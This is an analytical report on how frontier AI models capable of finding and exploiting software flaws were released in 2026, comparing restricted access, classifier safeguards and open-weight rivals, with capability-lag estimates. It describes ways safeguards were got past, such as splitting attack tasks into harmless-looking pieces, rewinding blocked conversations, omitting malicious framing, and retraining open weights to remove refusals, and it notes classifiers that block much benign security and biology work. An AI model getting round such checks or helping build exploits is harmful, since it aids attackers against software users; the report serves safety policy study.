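# Rival frontier AI models released with weaker safeguards: competitive pressure and the spread of hacking capability

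## Restricted hacking-capable models and the expectation that rivals would catch up

In 2026 general-purpose AI models became good enough at programming to find security flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them. Some developers responded by limiting who could use their strongest models. Others approached the same level of skill and released their models with fewer protections, or put them online for anyone to download. The effect of the limits depends heavily on what these other developers do, because an attacker needs only one model that is capable enough and has weak enough protections.

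A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers release these models in two main ways. A closed model stays on computers run by the developer or its licensed partners. Users send it requests over the internet, and the developer can monitor those requests, block some of them, or shut off the service. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model without permission. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse, such as training it to refuse certain requests or checking who its users are.

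### Finding a flaw and using it

A vulnerability is a security flaw in software, and an exploit is a working means of using it. An attacker must both discover the flaw and develop the exploit. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), explains the difference with a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets a program write past the memory it has set aside. Discovery means spotting the faulty lines of code. Exploit development means working out the exact input that corrupts memory in a useful way, so that the program crashes or runs code the attacker chooses.

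Working exploits have long been scarcer than known vulnerabilities. Attackers have exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, and turning a flaw into an attack took experts a good deal of time. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* says that a determined, well-funded group could probably have broken into most systems for the past 20 years, but often nobody bothered because skilled people are expensive and layered defenses made the work tedious. A model that does the tedious work cheaply would make more of these attacks worthwhile, even if it never invented a new kind.

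Releasing such a model is difficult because security work is dual-use. Someone who has just installed a fix may want an exploit to check that the fix holds, and an attacker would want the same exploit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats building a computer worm as almost never innocent, searching for vulnerabilities as usually innocent, and writing exploits as somewhere in between. The wording of a request for an exploit often does not reveal who is asking or why, so developers have started checking the user as well as the request.

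### The decision on Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, but said it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it offered access through Project Glasswing, a program for defending important software. Eleven outside organizations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The terms limited participants to cybersecurity work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

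Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking skills. Staff had begun using an early version on February 24, and in testing it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that the skills that made the model valuable to defenders would also speed up attacks if everyone had them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing from inside the company, were later more specific in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join those blocks into a complete one.

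Anthropic also said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class at scale, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on a less risky model. In the meantime, it monitored the Glasswing partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block their requests, because blocking would have interfered with legitimate defensive work. Preventing misuse therefore depended mostly on choosing the partners well and keeping everyone else out, but Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorized access through one of Anthropic's vendors.

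Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on which risks call for which protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the choice responsible but voluntary, and saw little that would reliably compel the next developer with a comparable model to show similar restraint.

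In its launch announcement, Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would soon proliferate, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". Glasswing was therefore meant to use the company's early lead to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool.

Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was in effect deciding who got one of the most advanced cyber capabilities ever developed, even as it consulted the US government. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge. What Comes Next May Push Us Beyond* credits the company with good intentions but objects to a private firm deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure got defended first. The essay also doubts that Mythos Preview was unique, because the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. Epoch AI treats the Aisle result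 as evidence about discovering vulnerabilities, and agrees that earlier models were already very good at this. But it finds a clear jump in exploit development, the skill that Cheng and colleagues say drove the decision to restrict access.

### OpenAI's restriction worked differently

On April 14, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI made its own limited release, GPT-5.4-Cyber. This variant of GPT-5.4 refuses fewer security requests and can analyze compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI added it to Trusted Access for Cyber, a program it had started in February that checks the identity of people doing security work and then relaxes some safeguards for them. At first, OpenAI limited access to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers, and it also gave the model to the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies.

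OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gives the variant's greater permissiveness as the reason for caution. Ordinary GPT-5.4 was already on general sale with safeguards that the company considered sufficient, so the Schneier essay isn't quite right to describe this as OpenAI declaring its new model too dangerous for the public. OpenAI expected versions of the same safeguards to suffice for its more powerful upcoming models too. It also wanted to include many more defenders than Glasswing, with thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and argued that no one should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves.

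OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public in late April, a little over two weeks after the Mythos announcement. On May 7, it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access on a single request. A user asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a common web toolkit, to confirm that a fix works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and may offer something safer, such as a scanner for outdated versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. GPT-5.5-Cyber also runs the exploit against a live target, which GPT-5.5 declines to do even with trusted access.

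OpenAI says it did not intend this first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the two companies had restricted different things. Anthropic kept everyone outside its program from using Mythos Preview in any form, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to everyone with safeguards and restricted the version with most of them removed. OpenAI's approach depends much more on the safeguards, because a stranger who gets past them has a strong model to work with. Sources disagree about how strong it is. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that recent tests put GPT-5.5 nearly level with Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI later found a wide gap in exploit development.

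By June Anthropic had moved to much the same arrangement. It announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations to the project, and on June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is a Mythos-class model with new classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly this came from a company that had judged no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had withheld Mythos-class models from the public for nine weeks. It continued to expand vetted access, with *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) in August and a three-tier verification program in October.

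### Why restraint by one developer runs out

There were good reasons in April to expect rivals to catch up. Anthropic had not built Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. It attributed the model's cyber skills to general ability in coding and reasoning, which every leading developer is trying to improve for commercial reasons, so a rival could develop the same skills without aiming to. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already describing similar results from his company's coding model. Just Security adds that Chinese developers had repeatedly matched US frontier models within months, partly through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). In late May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available in six to twelve months, between November 2026 and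 May 2027.

The forecast does not specify how well protected those models would be, which largely determines the risk of misuse. If two models can write the same exploit but one refuses, an attacker will use the other. Restricting a model therefore denies attackers only the capabilities it has beyond those of the best poorly guarded alternative. In April that advantage was probably large, at least for exploits, and withholding the model gave defenders time. The advantage shrinks as the alternatives improve, and it can disappear even if the cautious developer changes nothing.

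Just Security concludes that safeguards can work as a strategy only if every model with the dangerous capability has them, including Chinese open models. This seems broadly right, though I would put it slightly less absolutely because a delay also has value.

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what available models already make possible. This risk falls as alternatives with weak safeguards appear, but a comparable rival with strong safeguards lowers it much less.

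In an earlier case, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared people would use it to produce fake news. It then released the model in stages and published the complete version that November. By then the feared harms had not appeared and, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, alternatives were already available.

### Three kinds of rival model

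"A rival has caught up" can describe quite different situations, and they call for different responses.

The rival may sell a closed model with weaker safeguards, which lets attackers do things through its service that the more cautious developer would block. This difference in protection between two models of similar capability is the safeguard gap. The rival can still close the gap, because it can keep records of use, ban accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers in June 2026 after a US export-control directive required it to keep foreign nationals off them, as described in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The directive concerned nationality rather than a flaw in the safeguards, and Anthropic later restored access, but a developer can withdraw a model with weak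 safeguards in the same way.

Once people have copies of an open-weight model, its developer cannot see what they do with them or take the copies back, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. The important quantity is the capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching some level of capability and a later model, often an open-weight one, matching it. Distillation could shorten the lag. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier against distillation attempts, partly because a developer could release a distilled model without appropriate safeguards.

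A rival may also have a comparable model that it has not released. On the day of the Mythos announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing a single unnamed source, that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model for a small set of companies. Outside attackers cannot use such a model unless someone steals it or gains unauthorized access to it. It can still affect what other developers do, because a company that believes a rival is about to release may see less reason to wait. Outsiders usually cannot check whether that belief is true, and Axios did not name the model, so it is still hard to know how close OpenAI was that day.

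## The layers of a safeguard and which of them rival releases lack

Suppose someone asks a model to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. The model may lack the skill because its developer kept material on exploits out of the training data, or it may refuse because its developer trained it to. A separate program monitoring the conversation may stop it. If the answer gets through, the developer may still notice a pattern of such requests later and close the account. Some developers allow this kind of work only for people who have verified their identity, and any developer that hosts its own model can shut the model down.

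Whether a rival's release can have a given safeguard depends mostly on where that safeguard is located. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separates model-level safeguards from system-level ones. Developers train model-level safeguards into the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets those safeguards too. The developer runs system-level safeguards around the model on its own computers, and they stay there when the weights are released.

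### Filtering and refusal training

Filtering the training data means removing material about attacks before the model learns from it. If this works, the model lacks the skill however cleverly a user words a request. Filtering also holds up better than any other layer once a model is published, because a downloaded copy contains no filter to switch off, and anyone who wanted the skill would have to train it in. But defenders lose the skill too, and checking their identity can't restore something the model never learned. Filtering cleanly is also hard, because writing an exploit draws on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, tried filtering in October 2026 and reported that it made a modest difference.

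Once a model can write exploits, its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training stops people who ask openly and give up easily. It hinders legitimate users little as long as the model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A model released with open weights keeps its refusals, but someone who has the weights can undo the training. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse those models, because it measured only what a user can get through prompting.

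### The same weights under different safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but only Fable 5 has the cyber blocks, so comparing them shows the effect of system-level safeguards alone.

According to Anthropic's system card for the pair, the cyber classifier works in two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic weighted the training data toward long tasks that the model carries out by itself, because those tasks make widespread abuse possible. A weaker model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, takes over flagged requests, and the user gets a notice.

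One of Anthropic's tests gives a sense of how much help this safeguard withholds. The company gave each model a set of crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's usual outer defenses, and asked for an exploit that could run code of the attacker's choosing. Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4 percent). Opus 4.8, which responds instead when a Fable 5 user's request trips the classifier, succeeded in 8.8 percent.

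The classifier protects only when it triggers. On ExploitBench, a public test in which a model builds exploits for known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, the classifier flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. The model can therefore do a fair amount of work before a task starts to look like an attack. Anthropic's launch post reports that the model made no progress on its cyber evaluations with the classifiers on, but nobody in those runs was trying to get around them.

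Results are more mixed when people try to get around the safeguards. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could split a task into harmless-looking pieces and rewind the conversation whenever the classifier blocked it. It completed 5 percent of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 percent on Opus 4.8 and 73 percent on the older Opus 4.7, each with its default safeguards. A public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, but none produced a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. However, participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and they didn't have the programming access needed to automate their attempts.

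The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, got further. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack, but couldn't reliably get a complete one. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got a Firefox exploit from Opus 4.8 running with Fable's safeguards, using a method that took five days to adapt to the launch version.

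Anthropic expects the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. Such a short target makes sense only because the developer can watch for successful attacks and retrain the classifier. A developer that has given away the weights can't do either for copies of the model.

Anthropic's classifiers can hinder legitimate users more than the average trigger rate suggests. Anthropic reports that the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that average includes people who use the model to write emails. Someone who works in security will trigger the cyber classifier constantly, because Anthropic designed it to block dual-use work as well as plainly offensive work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that Anthropic blocks even though they are probably harmless,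 and which it made much wider than for any earlier model. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that downgrade a user to Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic reduced the false positives in Fable 5.1, but it still blocks some benign uses.

### Monitoring, identity checks and withdrawal

A patient attacker can spread an attack over many requests, none of which looks alarming alone. Partly for this reason, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who reach the models through other companies' platforms. Staff can then look for patterns and close accounts. This layer acts late, since the attacker may already have a working exploit by the time anyone spots the pattern. It also reduces legitimate customers' privacy. Anthropic has promised not to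 train on the stored data and to log every time a person views it, but customers who can't accept retention can't use the models. Developers can't monitor downloaded copies of a model this way, because those copies need no account and send the developer no records.

Identity checks mostly exist to let legitimate users do work that the classifiers would otherwise block. Anthropic directs people with dual-use security work to Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program, and Glasswing partners get Mythos 5. Applicants face paperwork and delay, which are probably hardest on independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them. Once a model's weights are public, there is no one to apply to, and an attacker has the same access as a verified defender.

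The last layer is withdrawing the model, which Anthropic had to do in June. A reported jailbreak prompted a US order on June 12 that restricted access by nationality. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating the exploit. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days, with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

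Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic had called the problem narrow from the start. The company's later testing supports that view, because every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration exploit. If so, the bypass added little risk. Withdrawal was still a blunt response, since Glasswing's defenders lost Mythos 5 too, and by June 30 only a set of US organizations had it back. Withdrawing a model also does nothing about exploits people have already obtained from it. But the withdrawal did stop all customers from using Fable 5 for 19 days. Z.ai could not have cut off access to GLM-5.2 this way, because it published the model's weights four days after the order.

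### Why GLM-5.2 refused some requests and not others

Z.ai, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on June 16. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. For its July assessment, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers with no added safeguards, which is how anyone hosting the model themselves would get it. The results therefore don't describe Z.ai's own service, where the company could add classifiers.

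CAISI tested GLM-5.2's willingness to help with attacks in two ways. It first sent 30 single requests, each written to have a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, for tasks such as planning an attack, writing malicious code and evading defenses. The model refused most of them. It remained resistant even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed.

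CAISI then gave it 10 tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 messages for each. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse once.

The two results are compatible because a model that has learned to refuse when it sees signs of bad intent finds none in an ExploitBench task. Each task gives the model a vulnerable copy of V8, the patch that fixes the flaw, and instructions to build the most powerful exploit it can. Nothing in the task identifies a victim or a motive, and a security team and a criminal could both want the result. The work also consists of many small steps, such as compiling a program or reading a crash report, and most of these look like normal debugging.

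CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive tasks when the framing isn't overtly malicious. This understates a serious gap, because attackers choose the framing and can leave out their purpose, which takes no skill and isn't even a jailbreak. A high refusal rate on openly malicious requests mainly measures how a model responds to attackers who disclose their intent.

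Fable 5's classifiers respond to the activity whether or not the user states a purpose, which is why they flagged nearly every ExploitBench run. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse all exploit work in the same way. But the model would then have refused every legitimate security researcher too, and an open-weight developer can't make exceptions for the ones it trusts. Anthropic can block so broadly partly because it can direct those researchers to another means of access. Losing identity checks therefore also makes strict refusals harder to justify, even before anyone tampers with the weights.

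TechCrunch reported a separate comparison by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relayed it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. These results probably agree with CAISI's finding, though they look harsher, because tasks that measure skill, such as ExploitBench's, usually come without a criminal backstory. The Next Web gives no details of SaferAI's tasks to confirm this.

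Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to do 73 percent of its short hacking tasks, so SaferAI's result does not show that the model was safe. Those tasks were mostly simple, and the attacker could retry for up to 400 turns, whereas SaferAI seems to have measured what happens when someone just asks. Opus 4.7 resists casual requests well but persistent ones badly. GLM-5.2 did not resist either kind of user unless they stated a malicious purpose.

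The pattern extends beyond Z.ai. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before the company published the model's weights. TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. Closed rivals can fall short too. According to The Next Web, testers at the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies could have used every layer described here, and they can still patch what Far.ai found.

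### Moonshot's filter and the test behind it

If system-level safeguards are lost when weights are published and refusals last only until someone removes them, the only option left for an open-weight developer worried about hacking is to publish a model that is worse at it. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in late October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

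Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of the method. Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as it scaled up the later stages of training. It traced the rise to security material in the general data for the middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning stage, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces its successes. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Maier takes this to mean that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, which is a generous reading given that some of the practice tasks were about security.

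Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test built on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a common platform for running web servers. The model gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code while the program's standard protections are on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for the previous Kimi model and for an open rival from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

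| Model | Score reported by Moonshot | Tasks solved, if the test had 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% | 19 |

The right-hand column is inferred from the four percentages, which all fit a test of 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If there were only 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the filter, which could easily be luck. The improvement over K3 is far too large to be luck. Even if the drop from filtering is real, it removed about a sixth of the new model's gain over K3, and the downloadable model still solves four in five exploit tasks.

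The filter probably had a modest effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its earliest and broadest stage of training. General programming ability also helps a model develop exploits, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview, and Moonshot deliberately kept that ability. Moonshot reports that the filtered model scores within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Ordinary users therefore seem to have lost little, but the result also suggests that the filter left much of the skill an attacker could use.

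Nobody outside Moonshot has seen the test, which is most useful for comparing the two builds. If Moonshot ran both through the same tasks in the same way, its choice of tasks matters less, because any quirk of the test affects both scores. The results are then reasonable evidence that filtering didn't remove most of the ability, and weaker evidence that it removed any. We can learn much less from them about how dangerous a model that scores 81 percent is, since that depends on how hard the tasks are and how much the hints give away. Comparisons with other companies' models are even less reliable, because a closed model whose safeguards interrupt the test will look less skilled than it is.

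Moonshot relies on such a comparison when it argues, according to Maier, that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Even if this is true, the closed models may come with classifiers, monitoring and the threat of a ban, while K3.1 Pro on a private server has none of these. A less skilled model can add more marginal risk than a more skilled one if it is the one attackers can use. The better baseline is what people could already download, and Moonshot has a stronger case on that basis than the one it made. On Moonshot's own test, the filtered model scores just below DeepSeek's open model, while the unfiltered build would have scored just above it. If the test had 21 tasks, though, each of those gaps is a single task.

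TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that Moonshot has since published the weights. Outsiders can now run their own exploit tests on the model. To check how much the filtering achieved, they would also need the unfiltered build, and publishing that would defeat the purpose of the filtering.

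## How many months separate restricted models from comparable rivals

To measure a capability lag, testers run the same tasks on a new open-weight model and on a series of older closed ones. They find the earliest leading closed model that scored about as well and count the months between the two release dates. The measured lag depends heavily on which tasks the testers use.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, with older closed models on two kinds of test. On short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of four months. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months covers both results.

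### AISI's July study

The short exercises were 70 tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, taking compiled programs apart, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest eight usually require at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

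GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty, so the match wasn't limited to easy tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI found the same matches on a larger set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, so the tight token budget on the smaller set doesn't explain the result.

The longer test used a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and works alone. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 on average and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the scores whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for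 the next step or was unable to keep a long plan going.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. But the ranges are closer to what an intruder has to do, so the seven-month figure deserves at least as much attention as the four-month one.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking even at release. DeepSeek therefore lagged the leading models by more than seven months on long attacks, which is outside AISI's headline estimate. This lag matters little for judging when attackers gain a capability, because they can use the best open-weight model available.

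In AISI's earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. It has narrowed most clearly on short tasks, where the lags for both new models are below that range. The seven-month lag on long attacks is within it. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

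The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so users' actual costs may differ.

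CAISI found a much smaller price advantage for the same DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, when it compared the model with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap US model of similar overall ability. Across seven benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. AISI had compared V4 Pro with an older flagship, Opus 4.5, and much of the roughly 45-fold price difference between those two is probably due to how expensive Opus 4.5 was.

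### Why other estimates differ

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. Its nine benchmarks cover hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each field has equal weight, so hacking contributes only a fifth of the result.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

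p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If V4 Pro had an even chance at some task, the formula would give Opus 4.6 about a 76 percent chance and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

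In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggests a lag of only two months. But DeepSeek chose the benchmarks itself, whereas CAISI committed to its set before it saw any scores. CAISI also included private tests, which are harder for developers to train for. On one, which involves rewriting programs in a different language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. On three public mathematics tests, V4 Pro was slightly ahead. CAISI's estimate is more convincing for general ability, but it can't replace AISI's five-month estimate for short hacking tasks.

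The research group Epoch AI has an index made up only of hacking benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses it to compare the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

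Epoch AI also counts the months differently. It counted back from October, when it published the comparison, while AISI counted back from the open-weight model's release. Epoch AI's figure therefore includes any time that GLM-5.3 had already been available. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives an example of the difference from an index of general ability, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4 and 93 days by December 3, although neither model had changed. Counting back from release measures how quickly developers catch up, while counting back from today measures how old the best downloadable capabilities are.

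| Open-weight model | Tests | Closest closed model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32-step network attack (AISI) | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
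| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking index (Mantell and Stewart) | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months, counted from October |

Estimates of how far the best open-weight model of the moment lags in hacking all fall between four and seven months. It is less clear whether open-weight models lag further in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, shorter than its figure for hacking. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was four months behind in hacking and six in general ability.

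A more serious reason for caution about these numbers in July was that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that April. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce that jump.

### Closed rivals took weeks

OpenAI had a model at a similar level to Mythos Preview about two weeks after Mythos was announced. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in two weeks, so the two companies must have been approaching the same level independently.

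OpenAI had caught up more fully in some skills than in others. CAISI tested both models with their system-level safeguards off. On capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the two were roughly level, with GPT-5.5 solving 70.5 percent and Mythos Preview 65.6 percent. On ExploitBench, the test of building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview reached 57.2 percent of the possible milestones and GPT-5.5 reached 40.7 percent. That difference is well beyond the margin of error and fits the gap in exploit development that Epoch AI had already pointed out.

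Anthropic's model was improving as well. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

By July, UK AISI / CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed The Last Ones, a test no model had passed before April. The strongest succeeded in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. The test was no longer hard enough to separate the leading developers.

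### Kimi K3 was well behind in July

AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, also included The Last Ones. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

That single success could understate the lag. K3 completed the range a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But Mythos Preview had already succeeded three times as often in its first test, and K3's average run got barely halfway through.

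K3 was weaker still at exploit development. It reached 32 percent of the milestones on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. K3 did not produce a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models produced 20 on average. The testers called their results preliminary, partly because Moonshot's hosting of K3 limited which tests they could run.

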